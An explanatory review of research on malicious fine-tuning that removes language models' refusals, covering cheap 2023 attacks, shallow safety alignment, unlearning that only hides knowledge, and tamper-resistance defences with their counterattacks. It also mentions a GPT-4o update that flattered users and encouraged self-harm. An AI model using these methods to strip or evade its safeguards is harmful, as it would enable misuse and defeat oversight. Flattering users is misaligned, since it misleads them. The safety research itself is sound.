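# Can safety training survive malicious fine-tuning, and how much does it matter as AI models grow more capable?

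## How does fine-tuning undo safety training?

Developers use safety training to teach an AI language model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples. Companies routinely fine-tune general-purpose models for specific work, such as legal drafting or hospital paperwork. In 2023 several research groups found that fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, for between a few cents and a couple of hundred dollars, while leaving its other abilities intact. Malicious fine-tuning of this kind is one form of tampering, which is any change to a model's internals that weakens its safeguards. How much it matters depends on who can access those internals and what the model could help someone do once it stops refusing.

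### How a model comes to refuse

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of one) in a text. The developer sets the weights in two broad stages. The first, pretraining, runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and adjusts the weights to make each token that actually comes next slightly more likely. Formally, pretraining minimises −log p(next token | text so far), averaged over all the text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during this stage and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

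A pretrained model only continues text, and one likely continuation of a dangerous question is an answer. Developers therefore train the model further, first on written examples of good replies and then on feedback, where people or other models compare replies and the model is trained to produce the preferred kind more often. In safety training, the good replies include refusals of dangerous requests. This training can be extensive. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's Llama-2-13B-Chat went through five rounds of it on about 100,000 examples.

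An outsider who fine-tunes the model repeats the same procedure with different examples. He supplies prompts and the replies he wants, and training adjusts the weights until those replies are likely. This can also change the weights that produce refusals.

Changing all the weights of a large model takes expensive hardware. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is cheaper because it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Where the original model multiplies an input x by a table of weights W, the adapted model computes Wx + BAx. B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W is 8,000 by 8,000, it holds 64 million numbers. If B and A are only 16 numbers wide, together they hold 256,000, or 0.4 percent of that. The result is a small file that anyone with the original model can attach to it.

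### Three attackers, and what counts as success

A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so the developer can filter traffic, watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty version. An open-weight model is a file that anyone may download. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update of GPT-4o proved excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote.

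Three kinds of attacker could fine-tune a model maliciously. The downloader downloads open weights and has the whole model on his own machine, so he can fine-tune it on whatever he likes for as long as he can pay, and switch off any filter that came with it. The customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples to a company, which trains its closed model on them and lets him query the result. He never sees the weights, and his examples have to pass any screening the company applies. The thief steals the weights of a closed model. He can then do everything the downloader can, possibly with a more capable model, and he avoids the company's filters and monitoring.

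For all of them, ending the refusals is not enough, because careless fine-tuning can leave a model that complies with requests but can no longer answer them well. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts tampering as successful only if harmful compliance rises and the model keeps most of its general ability, defined as at least 90% of its original score on a broad exam. By this standard, at least one attack succeeded on each of the 21 open-weight models tested.

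Casper and colleagues acknowledge that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defence can at best make removing them "sufficiently onerous". A safeguard's durability therefore means little unless it is measured against the attacker's resources, such as training examples, training steps, computing power or money. A safeguard that costs $50,000 to remove would stop most hobbyists, but a government could easily afford to remove it.

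### The demonstrations of 2023

Three papers from October 2023 showed how little it can cost to undo safety training by fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and a downloaded copy of Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, covering eleven kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5. Yang and colleagues tested eight open-weight models from five organisations with 200 questions on subjects that were not in the fine-tuning examples. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) tested a much larger model, which was the most capable open-weight model when it was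 released, and counted how many of 783 requests it refused.

| Work | Model | Outlay | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 examples, under $0.20 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 50 examples | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight models, 7 to 13 billion weights | 100 examples, one GPU-hour | 0% to 25.5% | 98.0% to 99.5% |
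| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | One GPU, under $200 | 5% | 99.4% |

The three groups measured compliance differently (a top harm score, a breach of the safety rules, the absence of a refusal), so the table's figures can't be used to rank the attacks. In all three cases, undoing safety training took far less effort than the training itself. The ten-example run on Llama took five training steps. Yang and colleagues reached 93 percent compliance with fifty examples on a model that had received 100,000 in safety training.

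Two of the papers also checked that the models still worked after the attack. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the average score of Llama-2-13B-Chat on six standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading fell from 55.8 to 55.1, while a few of the other models scored slightly higher than before. In Lermen and colleagues' experiment, the 70-billion-weight model's score on a widely used knowledge exam rose from 0.62 to 0.63.

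These figures measure how willing a model is to comply with prohibited requests. Even when a grader marks an answer as maximally harmful, the score is weak evidence that the answer would help a competent person do something they could not otherwise do. Lermen and colleagues thought the models of their day had limited scope for misuse, and their warning was about future models.

*Badllama 3* (2024) reports that the computing time needed to remove safety training fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

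Fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the user has no bad intentions. In 2023, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on ordinary, widely used sets of instructions and answers that were not meant to cause harm. The harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent after training on one such set and from 4.5 to 23.9 percent after training on another. Llama's rose from under 1 percent to between 12 and 19 percent. The malicious runs had a far larger effect, but any explanation of why safety training is so easy to undo has to account for these results too.

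### Knowledge stays, behaviour changes

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on a hundred examples, all in English, and it then answered 98.5 percent of the harmful test questions in Chinese and 92.5 percent in French. A hundred examples can't teach a model much, least of all about subjects they never mention, in languages they don't use. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned the harmful knowledge in pretraining, safety training had taught it to withhold that knowledge, and the hundred examples taught it to answer harmful questions in general.

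On this view, safety training is more like telling a model not to use some of its knowledge than like removing that knowledge. The transfer to new subjects and languages is good evidence for this, since a model that had lost the knowledge would have had nothing to transfer. This view doesn't explain why fine-tuning can undo safety training so easily. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some tested much more rigorously than others.

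### The first few words

The best-tested explanation concerns where a refusal appears in a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its responses to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They suspected that safety training did little more than make such openings likely.

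A little probability shows how that could be enough to look safe. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful reply, with h₁ its first token. The chance that the model produces the whole reply is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁).

If training drives the first factor to zero, the product is zero even if the second factor is 1. A model with these values would pass every ordinary safety test but would still complete any harmful reply that got started.

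The usual training methods do little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example answers for training do not write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal partway through. Training on feedback scores the model's own replies, so once these all open with an apology, it has no bad openings left to correct.

Qi and colleagues tested the idea in three ways. First, they added a refusal phrase to the start of each reply from base models, which are pretrained but have no safety training. The Llama base model's rate of harmful output fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase, so the opening alone accounts for most of the apparent safety. Next, they compared the safety-trained model's predictions with its base model's at each token of harmful replies. The predictions differed widely over the first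 few tokens and much less after that, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero when two models predict identically). Finally, they made the safety-trained model continue from the opening tokens of a harmful answer. Its continuation was harmful 42.1 percent of the time when given five tokens and 57.0 percent when given forty.

They then tracked a model during malicious fine-tuning. The gradients were largest on the first few tokens of each response, and the model's predictions for those tokens changed most. The attack succeeded on 1.5 percent of requests before fine-tuning, 22.4 percent after two training steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

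Apart from the forced openings, the evidence so far is only correlational. In a more telling experiment, Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning procedure to penalise changes in the model's predictions for the first five tokens, while leaving later tokens nearly unconstrained. With the same harmful examples, the attack's success rate fell from 88.9 to 4.6 percent on Llama and from 81.6 to 1.9 percent on Google's Gemma. This is strong evidence that the opening tokens matter. The penalty also reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, with little loss of performance on the user's task. When the model was fine-tuned for summarising, harmful compliance was 3.2 percent instead of 23.4, and the quality score was 50.1 instead of 51.7. As a defence, though, the penalty helps only those who run the training, such as a company with a fine-tuning service, because anyone who downloads the model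 can fine-tune it without the penalty.

Shallowness does not seem to be the whole problem. If it were, training a model to refuse even partway through a harmful reply should protect it from malicious fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained Llama on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Forced openings of forty tokens then worked 4.5 percent of the time, down from 57.0 percent. Malicious fine-tuning still worked, though its success rate fell in several cases.

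*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that the order of safety examples in training changes how far into a reply their effect reaches. A staged order made the suppression of unsafe text 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens, and the models resisted forced openings better. The shallowness of safety training is therefore a result of how developers usually train, and they could train differently. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) measured the model's internal state at special markers inserted partway through a reply and found that the signs of harmful content become clearer the further the reply has gone. The model therefore still represents the harm at the point where it no longer refuses.

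### What fine-tuning damages inside the model

For a model to refuse harmful requests, something must connect detecting that a request is harmful to producing a refusal, and fine-tuning may break that connection.

Work from 2026 supports this. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning has worn down a model's refusals, a simple linear readout of its internal state can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) traces the failure to a narrow pathway near the model's output that turns recognition into refusal. A narrow pathway would explain why refusals collapse so fast and are easy to restore.

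Malicious fine-tuning appears to do its damage in much the same place. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model on ten harmful examples progressively weakened its responses along the internal directions that its refusals depend on. The paper argues that this is more than the general forgetting that any further training causes. Qi and colleagues had suggested such forgetting in 2023 as one of two possible explanations for the harmless case. The other was a tension between being helpful and being harmless, so that training for more of one reduces the other.

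*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why training on arithmetic or computer code can affect the refusal pathway. At the start of such a run, the weights move in a direction with almost no component along the directions that safety depends on, so a developer who checked at that point would conclude that the training had nothing to do with safety. But as the weights move, the curvature of the new task's objective bends their path, and it can bend into the sensitive directions. On this account, that is why defences that only keep the first steps away from those directions tend to fail.

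### The pull of the pretraining data

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general explanation, that a model tends to revert towards whatever it has seen most of. They treat training as data compression, because a model that predicts a body of text well can also store it in little space. Under their assumptions, when a small amount of new data disturbs the model, its fit to the safety data worsens faster than its fit to the much larger pretraining data. If the pretraining data is k times the size of the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens about k times as fast. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches both but the weaker spring, representing the safety data, stretches more.

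The ratio is enormous. With two trillion tokens of pretraining text against, say, twenty million tokens of safety examples, k is 100,000.

The experimental support for this theory is suggestive but limited. In one set of experiments, the researchers saved a model at several points during training and found that training a later version back into an earlier one was easier than the reverse. This held in every comparison, though for the safety data the margins were sometimes tiny (a loss of 0.2320 against 0.2327 in one case). In another set, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe behaviour and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. The more safe examples a model had received, the faster its safety score dropped at first, before levelling off. The early drop was also steeper in larger models, over a range from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining.

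Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proof rests on an assumption about how text is distributed, that cost kept them from testing the effect across a full cycle of pretraining and safety training, and that they have yet to measure whether it grows with scale. The theory also treats new data as a disturbance of a certain size, but in the 2023 experiments content plainly mattered more than size. Ten harmful examples raised Llama's harmfulness rate to 50 percent, while general-purpose training sets raised it to 19 percent at most, though the runs differed in other respects. A pull towards the pretraining data may well help explain why harmless fine-tuning slowly erodes safety training, but it cannot be the main reason ten harmful examples have such a large effect.

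### Why deleting the knowledge afterwards has not worked

If safety training leaves hazardous knowledge in a model, an obvious remedy is unlearning, which is training meant to remove that knowledge from a finished model. Researchers often evaluate unlearning with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Scores fall after unlearning, which could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model has lost only the habit of producing it. In the second case, unlearning would leave the knowledge in place, as refusal training does.

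Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. They count a fact as removed only if the weights contain no information about it, meaning that the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. Nobody can compute that for a real model, so they built a test that approximates it. They collected facts that do not help one to guess each other, such as the years of unrelated events, and had a model unlearn all of them. Then they retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Retraining could not have taught the model those remaining answers, so if it got them right, the information must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

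Retraining mostly brought back the unlearned facts. For facts from pretraining, all three unlearning methods left a recovery rate of at least 88 percent, meaning that the unlearned model, after retraining, scored at least 88 percent of what the original model scored after the same retraining. The facts came back even when one method was applied so forcefully that it wrecked the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. In a control experiment, a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays was trained on four fifths of them and scored at most 31.2 percent on the rest, which is evidence against leakage between the facts.

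Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* while giving the attacker less help. They retrained unlearned models on public text that was loosely related to the forgotten subject but did not contain the answers. On WMDP questions with the answer choices removed, retraining raised the average score an AI judge gave one unlearning method's answers from 1.27 to 6.2 on a ten-point scale. In a toy version with lists of names, closely related text restored a forgotten pairing every time, more distantly related text did so 20 percent of the time, and gibberish 9 percent.

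*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) re-examines such results and attributes much of the effect to similar sentence structure, and less to shared subject matter. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) finds that retraining on one hazardous field can revive knowledge of another. Both results fit the idea that the model has a general habit of withholding, which covers many facts and is lost for all of them at once.

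Fine-tuning doesn't always fully restore what unlearning removed. With RMU, a popular unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal representation of dangerous material, Hu and colleagues could restore multiple-choice answers but not full sentences, so the result depends partly on the test format. Some unlearned models resist retraining altogether. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) examined eleven unlearned versions of one Llama model and found that the versions that recovered little after severe unlearning had collapsed in their general behaviour. The ones that still worked, including RMU's, regained 27 to 30 percentage points of accuracy with a modest amount of retraining.

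Deeb and Roger's test covers separate facts, so it provides little evidence about skills, such as programming, where learning one part helps with the next. Failing to recover a fact also wouldn't prove that the model had lost it. In a side experiment, Deeb and Roger planted the invented birthdays in a model by fine-tuning and then had it unlearn them. Two of the three unlearning methods held recovery below 35 percent, so knowledge added in a brief phase of late training was much easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. They had only one such dataset, and they suspect that what fine-tuning adds is superficial and easy to reverse. This result bears directly on safety training because models also learn refusals late in training.

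## Can a model be trained to resist fine-tuning?

Refusal training and unlearning shape how a model behaves at release, without accounting for later training. A developer could instead train the model before release so that fine-tuning it on harmful examples fails, takes too long or ruins the model. Researchers have worked on this since 2022. In the researchers' own tests, the best-known method makes hazardous knowledge much harder to recover but does little to protect refusals.

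### Self-destructing models

In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues assumed that the weights of capable models would eventually reach everyone through release or leaks, so they looked for a last line of defence in the weights themselves.

Pretraining normally gives an attacker a head start. He needs fewer examples and less computing power to teach a pretrained model a harmful task than to teach one whose weights are random. A self-destructing model would take away that head start for the harmful task and keep it for everything else. Henderson and colleagues measure the head start as

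advantage = (best harmful-task score from the released weights) − (best score from random weights),

with the same number of examples and the same number of attempts on both sides. At zero or below, the attacker might as well train his own model. The same comparison works for computing power: how much does the released model save him in reaching a given score?

Their method simulates the attack during training. At each step it copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for a few steps and measures how well the copy performs. It then adjusts the original weights in the direction that would have made the copy perform worse, while also training on a task the model should keep. This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to respond to further training in a particular way. Researchers mostly use it to help models learn new tasks quickly, but this method uses it to make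 the harmful task harder to learn.

The experiment used a very small language model and a mild stand-in for a harmful task. The model had to keep recognising people's professions from short biographies while resisting any attempt to teach it to recognise their gender from the same texts (with the pronouns neutralised). Simulated attackers, who could try fifty combinations of training settings, did about as well with the protected model as with one whose weights were random. Without the rehearsals, the method reduces to an older technique for stripping information out of a model, which didn't hinder the attackers at all. Rehearsing 16 steps was enough to hold off attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

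Sorting biographies into two groups is very different from answering open-ended questions. The defender also has to name the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it, as most later methods require.

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) judges such defences by four conditions. The attack should take many more training steps than it would without the defence (resistance). The model should remain as useful as it was (stability). The protection should hold against harmful examples that the defender never used (generalisation), and honest users should still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless work (trainability). Overwriting the weights with noise would give perfect resistance but make the model useless, so a figure for resistance means little without results for the other three conditions.

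### TAR: rehearsing the attack on a full-sized model

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with eight billion weights, against rehearsed attacks. They call the method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They assume the attacker has the weights and can run several hundred steps of fine-tuning, but cannot pay a large fraction of the cost of pretraining, since an attacker who could would be able to build an unprotected model. The main version of TAR is meant to keep the attacker from recovering hazardous knowledge, which the researchers measured with WMDP.

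TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to resist tampering. The researchers trained the model so that text on the dangerous subject produced fixed random patterns in its internal states, while it still predicted harmless text normally. This cut its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 27.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. With this safeguard alone, fine-tuning attacks brought accuracy back up to 61.6 percent on average.

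The inner loop then simulates an attacker by copying the current weights and fine-tuning the copy for 64 steps with one of six attacks. At intervals, it tests the copy on hazardous text that the attack did not use and computes a tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attack has failed. Testing at intervals saves compute because a single 64-step run also simulates many shorter attacks.

The outer loop changes the original weights to lower that loss. Doing this exactly would mean tracing how each of eight billion weights affects the copy after 64 rounds of training, which takes far too much memory. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, works out what change would improve the attacked copy, and makes that change to the original. In the same update, a retain loss computed on harmless text keeps the model useful. The researchers ran 750 of these updates for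 each subject.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks in the training set. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss on the hazardous text D_TR, and L_retain is the retain loss on the harmless text D_retain. The two multipliers λ set the balance between resistance and usefulness. For biology the researchers set λ_TR to 4 and λ_retain to 1. The retain loss is itself a sum of two terms,

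L_retain = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²].

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token of a harmless passage x, and h_θ(x) is the model's internal state as it processes x. The squared term penalises drift from the internal state of θ₀, the model before the rehearsals began.

### Why maximising entropy worked

Success depended on the choice of L_TR. An attacker trains the model to lower its cross-entropy on harmful text, which is −log p(correct next token). Henderson and colleagues had tried to make that quantity as high as possible after the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with this defence. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so pushing it up can make the defender's own training diverge. Even with a cap, training settled on weights from which the attacker's loss was very high for the first few steps and then dropped quickly, so the attacker could still succeed.

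They maximised entropy instead. Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over every token that could come next, and is highest when all tokens are equally likely. For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is log 128,256, or about 11.76.

The two targets differ because a model can have a high cross-entropy by being confidently wrong. Henderson and colleagues had encountered this problem with their two-way task, where an attacker can recover the right answers from a model that is always wrong by reversing its output. Reversing the output doesn't help if the model gives every option the same probability.

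With entropy as the target, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of its 64 steps. The protection also lasted well beyond 64 steps. In one attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7, while on a model protected by ordinary unlearning it fell in fewer than 20 steps to the range where the knowledge returns. In repeated runs with the training data in different orders, the protection was steady for 500 steps and varied after that. The evidence is all experimental, and the paper does not prove that entropy has to work better.

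### What TAR achieved, and at what price

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the finished models with up to 26 variants of fine-tuning, each 500 steps long, and ran the same attacks on models protected by unlearning methods such as RMU.

| Subject | WMDP accuracy, no defence | After attack, RMU | After attack, TAR | General accuracy, no defence | General accuracy, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
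| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The figures after attack are averages over all the attacks. In biology, the undefended model scored 45.5 points above guessing and the attacked TAR model scored 10.2 points above, so the average attack recovered a little over a fifth of the knowledge that the test can detect. Every earlier method in the comparison either allowed attacks to recover much more or severely damaged the model.

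An average overstates the defence's strength, though, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. Most of the 26 attacks left the biology score near guessing, so an average ten points higher means that a few raised it much more. Resistance was uneven against low-cost fine-tuning with LoRA and against some training settings unlike those in the rehearsals.

TAR's resistance depends heavily on which attacks are simulated during training. When the researchers left out an attack that had broken earlier versions of TAR, it raised biology accuracy to 58.7 percent. When they included a short version of it, the full-length attack reached only 29.7 percent, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9 to 35.2 percent. They take this as a sign that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but developers can do this only until release, and attackers can then keep looking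 for an attack the developer did not train against. Other researchers have since found TAR easier to break than the original results suggest.

The protection made the model much less useful. General accuracy on the biology-protected model fell from 67.3 to 54.7 percent, which is 81 percent of its original value. Under TamperBench's criteria, an attack that did that much damage to the model would not count as successful. A developer can choose a milder setting. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, general accuracy was 62.5 percent and average biology accuracy after attack was 39.9 percent.

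Ordinary fine-tuning still worked. Training the biology-protected model on economics texts raised its score on economics questions by five points and its WMDP score by two. However, when TAR resists an attack, the attacked model usually loses its general ability as well. This is a problem for some honest users, because a laboratory that fine-tunes the model on documents that overlap with the blocked subject could ruin its copy by accident.

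The gains were much weaker for refusals. Here the tamper-resistance loss is lower when the attacked copy still ranks a refusal above a harmful reply. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9 percent of disguised harmful requests, against 72.5 percent for the same model with ordinary refusal training. Its score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten. Before any attack, the TAR model was less safe, complying with 31.4 percent of the requests against 14.7 percent for the other.

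A likely reason is that the version for hazardous knowledge is meant to leave the attacker with a model that can't produce useful information on the subject, while the version for refusals protects only the model's tendency to withhold information it can produce.

### Scrambling what the model represents

Other researchers have concentrated on the internal states themselves, without rehearsing attacks. RepNoise, the method in *Representation Noising*, trains the model to minimise

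ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent.

The term ℓ_stability is the prediction loss on harmless text and keeps the model useful. The minus sign makes training increase ℓ_ascent, the prediction loss on harmful text. The term ℓ_noise measures, layer by layer, how far the model's internal states on harmful text are from random noise. The constants α and β set the balance among the three terms.

The noise term is included because a model can become bad at producing harmful text while its earlier layers still process that text well. Further training then only has to repair the last layers. If the internal states are indistinguishable from noise, they carry no information about the text that produced them, so their mutual information with it, which Deeb and Roger used to define a removed fact, is zero. The attacker would then have to rebuild the processing in the earlier layers too.

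Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7b-Chat, using a classifier that scores the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1. Attacks with 10,000 harmful examples raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74. With RepNoise, the score reached only 0.12 to 0.13. When they removed the noise term from RepNoise, the score reached 0.70 to 0.77, so nearly all the protection came from that term. Additional refusal training before the attack made no difference.

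These numbers hold only for harmful examples similar to those used in the defence. RepNoise generalised to new categories of harm only when the examples came from the same collection. When Tamirisa and colleagues attacked a RepNoise model with different examples, it complied with 74.5 percent of harmful requests, about the same as a model with no special defence.

Circuit breakers also work on internal states. This method trains the model so that its state on a harmful request is at right angles to the original model's, which disrupts the harmful answer. It works very well against attackers who can only type prompts. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, a model with circuit breakers complied with 1.4 percent of disguised harmful requests before tampering. After fine-tuning, it complied with 84.8 percent, more than the model with ordinary refusal training. The rotation doesn't destroy the original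 pattern, so fine-tuning can presumably teach the model to use it in its new position.

### Damping harmful updates

Vaccine and Booster, two methods by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, are designed to reduce the effect of harmful examples during fine-tuning. Vaccine adds small disturbances to the model's internal states during safety training, so that the model learns to refuse even when those states have drifted. Booster simulates a harmful update and trains the model so that such an update moves it less towards harmful answers.

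Neither method is designed to remove knowledge from the model. They suit a company that runs a fine-tuning service and worries about a few harmful examples among a customer's many harmless ones. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that defences of this type give diminishing returns as the harmful share of the data rises. Someone who has downloaded the weights can make that share as large as they like. In the RepNoise experiments, Vaccine lowered the harmfulness score from 0.47 to 0.28 under the mildest attack, which used 1,000 examples, but had no effect against 10,000 examples.

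### Making harmful training backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) takes Henderson and colleagues' term "self-destructing models" more literally. Its method, SEAM, aims to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general ability, so that an attacker who removes the model's refusals is left with one that answers every request poorly.

It does this through gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful replies and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. A small step of harmful training moves the weights by −r · g_h, where r is the learning rate, and so changes the ordinary loss by about −r · (g_h · g_b). This change is negative if the two gradients point the same way, so the harmful training also improves the model's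 ordinary answers. If they point in opposite directions, each harmful step raises the ordinary loss.

SEAM therefore includes the cosine similarity of the two gradients in its training loss, as *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) explains. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite, and training lowers it. A short attack might stop before it does much damage, so SEAM also raises the model's loss on harmful replies beforehand. The attack then needs more steps, each of which does more damage. A third term trains the model on safe refusals, which SEAM's designers found kept it more stable than training on ordinary text.

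Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) has the same goal but uses a simpler method. It trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. Fine-tuning that removes this behavior is then expected to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

SEAM's reasoning has a weakness in that it describes only a small step from the released weights. Two gradients that oppose each other at the start of an attack may no longer do so a hundred steps later, just as harmless fine-tuning can curve into the directions that refusals depend on. Only experiments can show whether SEAM works throughout an attack.

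### Slowing learning through the shape of the weights

Most of these defences try to make the attack take longer, and a simple example helps explain how far that can go. Suppose a model has a single weight x, and the attacker wants to bring it to 0 by minimising the loss ½hx², where h is the curvature, a measure of how sharply the loss bends. The gradient is hx, so one training step with learning rate r changes x to (1 − rh)x and multiplies the loss by (1 − rh)².

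With r = 0.1 and h = 1, each step multiplies the loss by 0.81, and 20 steps cut it to about 1.5 percent of its starting value. With r unchanged and h = 0.01, each step multiplies the loss by 0.998, and the same reduction takes about 2,100 steps. Flattening the loss a hundredfold would therefore seem to make the attack about a hundred times as long.

The attacker can undo the slowdown by raising the learning rate r to 10, because only the product rh matters, unless the model has other directions with higher curvature. In a direction with curvature 1, a learning rate of 10 turns x into −9x, which multiplies the loss by 81 at every step, so training diverges. Simple training uses one learning rate for all the weights, and that rate has to stay below 2 divided by the highest curvature. The length of the attack therefore depends on the ratio of the highest curvature to the curvature in the direction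 the attacker cares about.

The starting loss matters much less. With h = 1, doubling the starting loss adds only three or four steps to the attack. This fits what Tamirisa and colleagues saw when they maximised cross-entropy. The attacker started from a much higher loss but soon made up the difference.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) build a defence by deliberately creating very steep directions in the model's loss. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, which stretches the input by different factors, called singular values, in different directions. Their method, spectral deformation, multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a large number, such as 10,000, and adds a layer next to each that shrinks the result by the same factor. The model's outputs stay the same, but its loss now has directions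 of extreme curvature.

In the one-weight example, this means leaving the harmful direction at h = 1 and adding another direction with curvature 10,000. The learning rate must then stay below 0.0002. At 0.0001, the attack that took 20 steps takes about 21,000. If the defender raises the curvature further, the permitted steps become too small for the computer's arithmetic to register.

The method needs no training and took less than 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion weights. Scores on standard tests changed by at most one percentage point. The researchers tried it on an eight-billion-weight Llama model that had already undergone unlearning. Without the deformation, retraining brought WMDP biology accuracy above 60 percent within 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000, retraining broke the model within about ten steps at every learning rate tried, and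 accuracy stayed around 20 percent. Training algorithms that adjust for curvature also failed once the multiplier was large enough.

Of the four conditions, this method meets resistance and stability very well but fails trainability completely, because the steep directions block harmless fine-tuning as effectively as harmful fine-tuning. A company could still use it to keep customers from removing safeguards by accident.

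This defense offers much less protection against an attacker who knows what the defender did. Rosati and colleagues prove that such an attacker can restore fast training using compute that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. If the defender has raised the largest singular value to M, an attacker who trains a model k times as large can reduce it to the k-th root of M. For example, if M is one million and k is 3, the value falls to 100. If the defender squares M, the attacker only has to double k to bring the value down to the same level.

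They carried out this attack on a model with 360 million weights after deforming every layer. The attacker had to make the model about four times as large when the multiplier was 100,000 and about ten times as large when it was ten million. At worst, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

The proof also applies to defences other than spectral deformation. Under standard assumptions about how networks are built, changing the weight tables is the only way to raise the curvature without limit, so any defence that relies on unlimited curvature is vulnerable to the same counterattack. The researchers conclude that slowing down training cannot protect against a determined opponent, though it can deter people with little skill or money.

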